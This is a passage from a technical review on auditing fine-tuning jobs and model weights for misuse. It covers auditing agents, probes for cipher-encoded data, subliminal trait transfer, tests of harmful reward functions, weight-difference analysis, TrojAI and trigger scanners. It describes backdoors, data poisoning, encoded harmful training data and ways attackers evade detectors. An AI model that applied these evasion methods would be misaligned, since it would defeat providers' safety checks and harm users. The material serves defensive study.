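| Data, questions, targeted elicitation, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
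| All of these and a tool for running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly useless. An agent that doesn't know what to ask gets ordinary answers, which is consistent with the arithmetic on blind testing. Examining the data alone worked better than either test of the model alone, and using the data to decide what to test worked best.

In the rest of the table, more tools did not always improve detection. With all the tools, the agent caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1% but only 6.2% at a rate of zero, where a smaller set of tools caught 45.3%. This is partly because an agent with more tools also finds more problems in harmless models. Ordinary fine-tuning does weaken some safeguards, and a persistent auditor can get even a harmless model to give a harmful answer.

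The other part of the explanation is arithmetic. The 1% figure for the full set corresponds to a threshold of 9, at which the agent flagged about 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one of the 100 harmless ones. To avoid that one false alarm, a provider would have to raise the threshold to 10, which only about ten harmful audits reached. With targeted elicitation and summaries but no code tool, the agent caught nothing at zero false positives, so at least one harmless audit must have scored as high as any harmful one.

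The first two columns of the table depend on the scores of one or two harmless audits. Adding the code tool seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but running code is unlikely to explain a gain of 52 percentage points, since the agent sometimes used the tool only to pick random line numbers or write down its thoughts. At a false positive rate of 5%, where the results depend on a few more harmless audits, detection ranges only from 57.6% to 60.1% across the sets that combine the data with a benchmark.

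Pooling audits helped with this kind of noise. In a second design, ten agents audited the same job separately. Another agent then read their assessments, could consult their transcripts, and investigated further before giving the only score used. When agents could only inspect the data and question both models, pooling raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% at zero false positives, and from 40.4% to 55.8% at a 5% false positive rate. A single agent can fixate on a few odd examples, but ten are unlikely to fixate on the same ones. Even at the 5% rate, the pooled agent still missed the harm in almost half the audits of harmful jobs, which suggests that more repetition would not catch it.

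A single audit with the same two tools took a few minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would presumably cost somewhat more than $10, so cost is not the main obstacle.

Detection also depends on which model runs the agent. When the agent had the data and could question both models, it detected 16.6% with OpenAI's o3 and 20.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, at a 1% false positive rate. Qwen 2.5 72B was too poor at eliciting harm to be of much use. All three models are more than a year old, so a current model could probably do better than the table shows with the same tools.

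### Which jobs the agent misjudged

With access to every tool and a threshold of 9, the agent caught each of the eight harmful jobs at least some of the time. It caught the job built on number sequences least often. When the agent suspected this job, it was often because of how the prompts were worded. In one sample report, the agent scored the job 6 even though the suspect model gave harmful answers on 4.3% of the benchmark, less than the base model's 5.3%. The encoded jobs were harder for the agent than the plain ones, especially when it had to track word order over long passages.

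The backdoored job received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent's own training included documents about "sleeper agents", a term for models with such backdoors. If so, the result is stronger evidence that the agent can detect well-known attacks than that it can detect new ones. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker could do better.

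Among the harmless jobs, the protein dataset scored worst. In one report, the agent gave it a 6 after finding that the tuned model would analyse proteins for their potential as weapons, which the base model had refused to do. The teaching examples of insecure code also got a 6 in a sample report, which found that the tuned model had begun to write vulnerable code without being asked. The Kashmiri model got a 4 because it tried to answer dangerous requests in Kashmiri, although its answers were mostly gibberish.

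These scores are false alarms if the audit is meant to find bad intent, but perhaps not if it is meant to find weakened safeguards.

### How firm the 1% is

The 1% figure comes from 100 audits of harmless datasets, but these were not independent, because the agent audited each of five datasets 20 times. If they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's judgement of that dataset varies, but not how it would judge other datasets.

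The study included only five harmless jobs, so it could have missed a type of harmless job that the agent would nearly always flag. If that type made up a share q of all harmless jobs, five random picks would all miss it with probability (1 − q)⁵, which falls below 5% only when q exceeds 45%. The five datasets therefore can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that a provider would falsely accuse a large share of its customers. However, the researchers didn't pick the datasets at random. They chose some because they were difficult, so the false positive rate on everyday jobs could also be lower than 1%.

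The detection rate of 56.2% has a similar weakness. It is an average that gives eight methods equal weight, and there is no reason to think that real attackers use them equally often. The threshold also comes from the same audits that were used to measure performance, which tends to inflate the result.

### What a provider would see

Even if both rates are exactly right, most flags will be wrong when harmful jobs are rare, as the earlier example of 10,000 jobs showed. Let π be the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is then

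πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 1 in 1,000 of 100,000 jobs is harmful, the agent catches about 56 of the 100 harmful jobs and misses 44. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs, so about 5% of its 1,055 flags are correct. The table varies the other assumptions and keeps the detection rate at 56.2%.

| Harmful jobs | False positive rate | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
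|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 56 | 5,395 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 56 | 100 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

The share of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, since no provider has published the real share. The example also assumes that real harmful jobs resemble the eight harmful jobs in the study, that real harmless jobs resemble the five harmless ones, that the provider audits each job once, and that attackers don't respond to the audit. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a customer who can try again after a rejection gets another chance to pass.

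If 1 job in 1,000 is harmful, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.06% for half the flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is that low, a researcher would need to test it on around 5,300 different harmless jobs, about a thousand times as many as in the study, and get no false alarms.

A provider could instead give flagged jobs a second review. If a second audit had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first audit's, about 32 harmful jobs and 10 harmless ones would remain flagged. Three quarters of the remaining flags would be right, but 68 in 100 harmful jobs would be missed. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. The protein job, for example, would look just as suspicious the second time, because its safeguards really had become weaker. A human reviewer who could ask the customer what the model is for would have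 new information.

### Detecting encoded requests from a model's internal activity

Encoded training data gets past an ordinary content filter because the filter can't decode it. The tuned model can decode it, so its internal activity should contain some trace of the meaning. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tested whether a monitor could detect that trace.

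Their benchmark, CIFR, pairs harmful jobs that use seven encodings with harmless jobs in general conversation, protein science, and school and university subjects. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each dataset, then trained a single linear probe on many of the tuned copies at once, so that it would pick up what the copies had in common. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the model's internal values, taken at the last word fragment of the input, into a probability of harm. They kept three encodings out of the probe's training to test whether it could detect harm in an encoding it had not been trained on.

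They compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation tool, a frontier model instructed to watch for encoded messages, and the tuned model itself, which they asked to judge its own input. The table gives the share of encoded harmful requests that each recognised.

| Monitor | Four encodings used in the probe's training | Three encodings kept out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Separate frontier model | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
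| The tuned model itself | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| Probe | 100% | 96.8–99.5% |

An average can mislead here because an attacker needs only one encoding that works. The frontier model recognised every harmful request in most of the encodings but fewer than half in one of them. The tuned model did better than might be expected of a model that the attacker has trained. Unlike the probe, though, this check relies on the model's own report of its input, which an attacker could also train it to falsify.

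The main gap in the evidence is that Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to evade it. They also left out jobs that carry information through innocent variations in wording, which are central to Davies and colleagues' argument against record-by-record screening. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly, so the training data had to include some encoded examples. Harmful jobs may also leave more than one trace that a probe can detect. The researchers repeatedly removed the direction that the latest probe used and trained a new probe on what remained, and the first hundred probes worked almost equally well. A provider could train several, but an attack might conceivably leave the direction of any particular probe untouched.

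The probe runs while the model is in use, so it checks individual messages rather than training files. It can catch a harmful job that the auditing agent let through. But it has to process every message that customers send, and at that volume even an error rate well under 1% produces many false alarms. The need for such a monitor may grow, because the gap between performance on encoded text and on plain text was smaller for larger models in the study.

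### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, in which a fine-tuned model acquires a trait from data that contain no mention of it, even in code. Unlike with encoded data, an auditor has nothing to decode. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write material unrelated to owls, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists, and the student inherited the trait, according to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

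This works when teacher and student start from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets it out for a student that learns to match the teacher's outputs. Let Δ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. When training minimises the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

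Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

Because a square can't be negative, the first step moves the student either towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the inputs are. This argument doesn't depend on the content of the data, so even a careful reading of the data may not reveal the trait.

The effect extends beyond numbers to prose. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) trained a student model on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, written by a model with a favourite animal. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. Filtering out favourable remarks about the animal would not have prevented this, because the text contained none.

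An auditor may still have other ways to find the trait. Madl compared the student's first step with the teacher's change before any further training. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the angle between the two predicted the amount of transfer almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997), but calculating it requires the teacher's weights, which a provider often won't have. In language models, preferences about single words spread mostly through related words. When Madl excluded the name of a target, such as a company, from what the student was trained to predict, the student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. The comparison before training did not reliably warn of this, but comparing the finished student with its base model did, because the name stood out as unusually probable.

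Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, was harder to detect. Student models acquired it at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and all four of Madl's audits missed it in two families of models. The evidence comes from a single author and from models of up to about 7 billion weights. If the result holds up, there is no working audit for habits of behaviour, which matter more for safety than favourite words do.

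Other proposals examine a dataset as a whole. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* mentions one that averages a model's internal representations over all the examples. This fits the mathematical point that evidence too faint to see in one record can add up over many. The same review describes a method that keeps a trait out of a model's answers if only a minority of several datasets carry it, but the model still learns the trait.

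It is uncertain how much this matters for misuse. The evidence for transfer between different base models is mixed. Egler and colleagues consider subliminal learning a less likely way to attack a tuning service, because the attacker may need a harmful teacher with the same architecture. Accidents could be the bigger risk, since many businesses train models on text written by other models. To guard against accidents, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it, but a provider that has only the training file can't do either.

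### Harmless data that weakens safeguards

Experiments in 2023 showed that fine-tuning on everyday instruction sets can weaken a model's refusals, and narrower tasks can do the same. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The drop was smaller than with openly harmful data, but an auditor inspecting the mathematics problems would find nothing to object to.

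Some examples may still do more damage than others. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it shifts a model's internal representation in the direction associated with complying with requests. In most comparisons using the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples produced less safe models than fine-tuning on the top 1,000 from competing methods. A provider could therefore drop or down-weight the worst examples before training. But the score is specific to one model, and an auditor has to run that model to compute it. A high score is also not evidence of intent, since the examples come from public datasets that thousands of people have used in good faith.

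### What the job record adds

Auditors rarely use a job's settings, and the published experiments give little evidence of how useful those settings are. Egler and colleagues gave their agent the names of the two models and the training file, but not the settings. Their appendix shows that three of the eight harmful jobs made ten passes through the data, while none of the harmless ones made more than three. A rule that flagged ten passes would have caught those three harmful jobs without a false alarm, but it would work poorly in practice because customers with small datasets have good reasons to make many passes. Settings are probably more useful for explaining why a model trained on innocent data has become less safe, since the learning rate and batch size can contribute to the change.

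Knowing which tasks a job covered has a clearer value. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) is a method for finding a model that someone has poisoned to give biased content on one task. The auditor first gives the base model and the suspect model the same inputs and measures how far apart their predictions for the next word are. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P and Q as the two sets of predicted probabilities and M as their average, it is

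JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. The auditor examines the task with a suspicious divergence and looks for words that the suspect model uses far more than the base model on that task.

When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the auditor's list of candidates, the method missed most of the poisoned models. An auditor who didn't know which tasks the tuning had covered also mistook the vocabulary of a legitimate task for biased content. An attacker who knew the procedure could evade the second stage with an attack that still succeeded more than 60% of the time. A hosted provider can supply what the method needs because it has the base model and the training file, but someone who finds the model on a public hub may have neither.

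### Auditing a reward function

An auditor can read the grader (or reward function) used in reinforcement fine-tuning if the provider stores it. Some newer services leave the grader on the customer's machines, which lets customers train a model to act in their own software environments. The provider sends the model's answers to the grader and gets back numerical scores.

In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used a commercial service called Tinker to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a reward for harmful answers, for as little as $20. The harmfulness score that a judge model gave its answers rose from 5.3% to 53.0% on one benchmark, from 0.2% to 67.7% on a second and from 0.3% to 79.2% on a third. Harmfulness also rose for kinds of request that the researchers had not found in the training questions.

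Their defence tests the reward function from outside. For each question, the model being trained normally produces a group of 24 answers. The provider secretly replaces some of these, six by default, with openly harmful answers from another model, and sends the whole group to the customer for scoring. It then computes

δ = mean score of the planted answers − mean score of the model's own answers

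If δ is zero or more, the provider treats the reward function as harmful for that question and reverses the scores, so that training discourages the answers the customer's function rewards. Suppose the planted answers average 8 points and the model's own average 1. Then δ, the difference, is 7, and the provider reverses the scores. If the customer is teaching the model arithmetic, the planted answers score 0 and the model's correct answers score 1, so δ is negative and training goes ahead with the customer's scores unchanged.

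In tests on the researchers' own system, the defence missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful function had scored. It missed up to about 30% when an adversary who knew of the defence altered the scores to evade it. The altered scores also degraded the training signal, and the models became no more harmful than under the ordinary attack.

False positives were far more common early in training, at up to 75% of harmless groups. The model fails nearly every task at that stage, so its own answers and the planted ones all score zero, and the test counts the resulting δ = 0 as a positive. Huang and colleagues explain that this did little harm because training depends on how an answer's score compares with the rest of its group, and reversing the scores changes nothing when they are all equal. The models learned their legitimate tasks about as well as without the defence. A test that is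 far too unreliable to justify closing a customer's account can therefore be good enough for deciding how to treat a batch of answers.

How well the defence worked varied with the legitimate task that accompanied the harmful questions. The table gives the average harmfulness score after training.

| Legitimate task | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic card game (EZPoints) | 28.6% | 6.8% |
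| Household tasks in a text world (AlfWorld) | 59.4% | 14.5% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 61.1% | 22.0% |

The last two results with the defence varied widely between runs, with spreads of 11.5 and 14.0 points. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The defence added 3.8% to training time and 46.7% to the memory needed. Because the planted answers are openly harmful, the test is best suited to reward functions that favour open harm. Huang and colleagues did not show that the test would expose a reward for something subtler, such as a slight bias in advice.

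### Reducing harm without a verdict

Reversing a suspicious reward is one of several ways to make a job safer without first deciding whether the customer intends harm. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, groups these defences by when they act. Providers can harden the base model before fine-tuning, reduce the influence of suspect examples during it, or repair the model afterwards by removing the weights that seem responsible for the harm. *Antibody* (2026) combines the first two approaches and reports that this reduced the effect of harmful examples and improved learning of the customer's legitimate task.

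Mistakes do less harm when a provider reduces the weight of suspect training examples than when it flags them. Underweighting a harmless example slows a customer's training slightly, whereas a false flag can block the job. But a provider that only weakens an attack doesn't learn who attempted it. The customer can adjust the data and try again, or use the same data to fine-tune an open-weight model.

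A provider cannot assume that one defence covers every kind of fine-tuning. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that most earlier defences assumed the attacker would use supervised fine-tuning, and that in early experiments attackers could readily get past them with reinforcement learning.

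## Experiments on reading model weights

Providers can inspect a training file or test a reward function because customers have to supply them, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub often has only the weights. If the base model is public, the downloader can work out exactly which weights the fine-tuning changed. Working out what the changes do is much harder, since even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights. The theorems on undetectable backdoors rule out a method that works against every attacker, so only experiments can show which backdoors a given method finds and how often it flags a harmless model.

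### The weight difference and its main directions

A language model processes text in layers. Every token has a vector, or list of numbers, that passes from layer to layer. Each layer has some matrices that read the vector and others that add something to it. For each matrix, an auditor can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's. Suppose a matrix has only two rows and two columns:

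| | Suspect model | Base model | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 1 | 3, 4 |
| Row 2 | 0.4, 2.7 | 0, 3 | 0.4, −0.3 |

Multiplying the weight difference by an input vector gives what the fine-tuning added to the matrix's output. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the first row gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and the second gives 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0, so the addition is (5, 0). For the input (0.8, −0.6), it is (0, 0.5). Both inputs have length 1, but the fine-tuning changed the output ten times as much for the first.

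Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure in linear algebra, finds such inputs for any matrix and sorts them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here ΔW is the change in one weight matrix. Each singular vector v is an input pattern, the matching singular vector u is the direction of the added output, and σ is the strength of the effect. In the example, σ₁ is 5 and σ₂ is 0.5, so the first pair accounts for 99% of the squared size of the change (25 out of 25.25). For a matrix with thousands of rows, an auditor hopes that a few strong pairs describe most of what the model learned. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 has at most eight pairs for each matrix, while full fine-tuning can spread the change over many more.

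In a backdoored model, some of the v vectors should point towards the trigger, because the model had to learn to react to it, and some of the u vectors should point towards the hidden behaviour. An auditor can translate a u vector into words by passing it through the model's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary.

However, strength does not measure harm. If the first pair in the example came from learning a customer-service style and the second from a backdoor, an auditor who kept only the strongest pair would miss the backdoor.

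### Why harmless fine-tunes look alike

Subtracting the base model removes everything the suspect model learned before fine-tuning. According to Khilar, *Watch the Weights*, a 2025 paper by Zhong and Raghunathan, found that results varied a lot between models without this step.

Subtracting the base model's weights still leaves many harmless changes. Khilar scored each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference ΔW acts on it, measured as the length of ΔW·x, where x is the token's vector. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of +0.78. Fine-tuning tends to push a given base model in the same few directions whatever the data, so tokens that lie along those directions get high scores every time.

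To correct for this, Khilar compared each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes:

z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose a common word scores 40 in the suspect model and averages 38 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 4. Its z is an unremarkable 0.5. A rarer word that scores 12, against a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, has a z of 8 and goes to the top of the list. In a test on three backdoored models, ranking words by z revealed the trigger in all three, while ranking them by raw score revealed it in none.

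An auditor therefore needs more than the base model. Khilar's method uses at least five clean fine-tunes and a separate clean reference model, though these can come from a different task than the suspect's. They may also need to have been trained in a similar way to the suspect. When Khilar used the same score only to flag suspicious models, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored just above the threshold. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical size cut the false alarms from two in six clean models to none. An auditor rarely knows what learning rate was used to train a stranger's model, so a threshold that works in the laboratory may not suit it.

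### Sealed tests in the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI to find backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final account of the programme.

The programme tested detectors in rounds. The organisers began each round by publishing a set of training models, but kept the test models on machines run by NIST, the US standards institute. Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which ran on virtual machines without network access. The teams received scores and logs, but limits on how often they could submit made it harder to tune a detector by trial and error. The organisers also ran the detectors on the published models to see how much worse they did on the test models.

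Over the whole programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Only 194 of the 19,264 models, or 1%, were large language models.

| Round | Public models | Sealed test models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 (for comparison) | 1,656 | 504 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
| Instruction-tuned language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |
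| Removing trojans from language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 |

A dozen models is very few for training or testing a detector. If half the test models in the April 2024 round had trojans, each one a detector missed would have lowered its detection rate by 17 percentage points.

Two strategies dominated the programme: weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast, needed little computing power, and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference models. Its performance fell significantly on large and complex models because the trojan's trace became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to an input that sets off the trojan. It needs far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds,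 especially as the models grew. They consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

Models trained from scratch start from different random numbers, so even two clean ones have very different weights. Fine-tuned models were easier to check in this respect because their weights move only a little from a shared starting point, which helped weight analysis in particular. But detectors remained sensitive to how a model was built, and Reese and colleagues list robustness to training settings, model configuration and data among the unsolved problems.

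The testers also found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger, and a detector may flag it. False positives were a major problem throughout the programme, and many were ordinary classification errors. The testers tried to limit false positives by releasing only models that met an accuracy standard. Public hubs have no such standard, so false positives are probably more common there.

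### Adapter classifiers and trigger scanners

Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognise backdoored LoRA adapters from their weights. According to Khilar's review of the field, some of these classifiers separate benign adapters from poisoned ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But they need labelled examples for every base model, in one case 400 benign adapters and 100 poisoned ones. They also detect only whether an adapter looks poisoned, and don't identify a trigger or a behaviour.

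Their accuracy may also fall with model size. Khilar cites a 2026 preprint by Lelle in which the AUROC dropped from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for one with 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. The thresholds also did not transfer between models. These results agree with TrojAI's experience, but they come from a single study.

Trigger inversion has had mixed results on language models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, methods that searched for triggers by calculation recovered roughly one in six (a recall of about 0.16). The organisers described this as comparable to sampling sentences at random.

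A newer scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), did far better. Khilar treats it as the standard that a weights-only method has to match. The scanner tries 510 ways of drawing text from the suspect model and looks for phrases that capture an unusual amount of the model's attention. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false positives. Unlike weight analysis, it requires running an untrusted model, though doing so on an isolated machine reduces the risk.

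### Finding a trigger in the weights

In a November 2026 preprint, Khilar, an independent researcher, tried to identify the trigger without running the suspect model. The test models answered questions about capital cities. The backdoored ones normally answered like the others, but agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested when a short trigger phrase came before the question. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared words with the trigger but came with correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual phrase.

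After developing the method on other backdoors, Khilar wrote down the procedure and ran it unchanged on trigger phrases invented later. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger phrase. Eight of the backdoors were in versions of SmolLM2-360M and six in versions of GPT-2-medium, two small models with different designs. An auditor with one token of the phrase could try likely completions and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

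The 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each. Six successes out of six are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 61%. Khilar also ran the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where it succeeded six times out of six, but left these results out of the total because the model had learned the underlying task poorly.

The method detects a trace of the training rather than the backdoor itself. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The behaviour seems to be stored redundantly across roughly the first eight layers, and no group of four layers was essential to it. The method also ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. Finding the trace therefore does not prove that the backdoor works, and a model can still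 be unsafe after the trace is erased.

The token can still help a defender. In a test on six backdoored models, deleting the token from incoming prompts reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. Further training on clean data, a more common remedy, left the average success rate at 99% in a set of 17 models.

In Khilar's tests, the method failed when the attacker knew how it worked. Recovery fell to none of 16 models when the attacker knew which layers the method scans, and to none of eight when the attacker knew the formula. In the second case, evading the method did not weaken the backdoor. However, when Khilar looked at the scanned parts of the network separately, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of those eight models. A longer list of candidates might therefore have included it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms such a list would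 cause.

All these models had at most half a billion weights and learned one artificial task, and the triggered examples made up 12.5% of the training data. The falling accuracy of adapter classifiers gives reason to doubt that the 14 out of 14 result would hold for a model ten or a hundred times as large.

### Finding the hidden behaviour

An auditor can also look for a backdoor's effects instead of its trigger. *Watch the Weights* does this by using the strongest u vectors to monitor a model in use. The monitor records how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each vector on harmless prompts, then flags any prompt that produces activity outside the usual range. Khilar reports that it caught between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts, depending on the model, at a false positive rate of 1% or less. But because the monitor checks prompts, it cannot expose a backdoor until someone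 uses the trigger.

Two other methods compare the base model and the suspect model on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues average each model's internal activity over the first few tokens of many texts, subtract the base model's average from the suspect model's, and translate the difference into words. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activity even on unrelated text. Diff Mining, by Kocher and colleagues, uses only the models' outputs and counts the tokens that the suspect model favours more than the base model does.

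Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, were the first to test these approaches on the same models. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The first three made the model repeat a hateful sentence, bring up whales and comply with harmful requests, respectively. The last two were triggered by a topic rather than a phrase. The model brought up whales when asked about classical music and gave negative answers to questions about Elon Musk. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. They also trained a second version of every backdoored model to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, which made 12 settings in all.

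Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the rank of the highest-placed word that described the hidden behaviour, such as "whale". The best method was a new way of reading the weight difference. Later layers rotate and amplify an earlier layer's output, so a direction from the middle of the network may look meaningless when the auditor feeds it straight to the output layer. The new method corrects for this with a matrix that estimates, from ordinary text, how a small change in one layer affects the last layer.

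The table gives the ranks for this method and for Diff Mining. "Evasive" versions were trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. The control is a harmless model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

| Backdoor | Weights: ordinary | Weights: evasive | Weights: control | Outputs: ordinary | Outputs: evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentence | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
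| Whales, after a trigger phrase | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Whales, for classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight method listed a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Comparing outputs worked just as well on the whale backdoors and the hateful sentence, as long as the attacker didn't try to hide them. The ordinary whale model almost never mentioned whales without its trigger, but it made the word slightly more probable, which was enough for the comparison to detect.

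#### What the controls exposed

Harmful compliance is the most important case for misuse, but the control undermines the result. In the LoRA version, words of refusal such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the harmless control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. The method therefore detected that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. The word list can't show whether training made refusals more or less common, because reversing the signs of the singular vectors u and v together gives an equally valid decomposition.

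Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same problem when they looked for triggers by searching the matrices that read each token's vector, an approach similar to Khilar's. The trigger, or a word for the triggering topic, ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked between first and third in the corresponding controls. Training on a phrase changes the weights detectably even if the phrase triggers nothing harmful, so an auditor has to test every candidate by running the model. For the hateful sentence and the whale phrase, the search found words from the behaviour instead of the trigger.

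They also tried one step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, sampling text from the suspect model in the hope that it leaks the trigger. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. This suggests that leakage alone is an unreliable way to find triggers, though it does not test the full scanner.

#### Why the score is not a detector

The researchers had to know which word to look for before they could calculate its rank. They chose the target words by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered triggered prompts, but a real auditor has neither the trigger nor the control. The auditor gets only a list of words. For the first whale backdoor, the weight method's list starts with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and single letters. An auditor might well notice "whale", but a model for a company that sells whale-watching tours could produce much the same list. The researchers set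 no rule for when a list counts as suspicious, so they can't give a detection rate or a false positive rate.

No method in the study withstood both kinds of evasion. Training the whale model to leave no trace on ordinary prompts moved "whale" from 1st to 8,582nd place in the output comparison but did not affect the weight method. In two variants designed to evade the weight method, "whale" fell to 101st and 261st place under that method but stayed first in the output comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, which would have exposed each of these variants, but the study did not include a model designed to evade both at once.

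The backdoors may also have been easier to find than many real ones. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, whereas harmful records made up 1% of one file that Egler and colleagues audited. If a backdoor makes up only a small part of a large job, the strongest singular vectors will mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this case. Their study is a preprint that used one base model and one training run for each version, so small differences in rank mean little.

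### Frontier models as readers of weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could identify the purpose of a small neural network from its raw weights. A team at the Alan Turing Institute in London then tried this on models that they had poisoned. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) describes the work as the preliminary results of a three-day sprint. AI models wrote most of the code, and nobody has independently reviewed it.

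The researchers gave Astra the weights of two language models as plain text. Each model had 190 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Astra could read and write files but could not run code. One model had been poisoned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The researchers told Astra that one of the two was poisoned and asked which, so a random guess would be right half the time.

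| Task for GPT-6 Astra | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with an openly malicious persona, against a harmless one | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, against a harmless one | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

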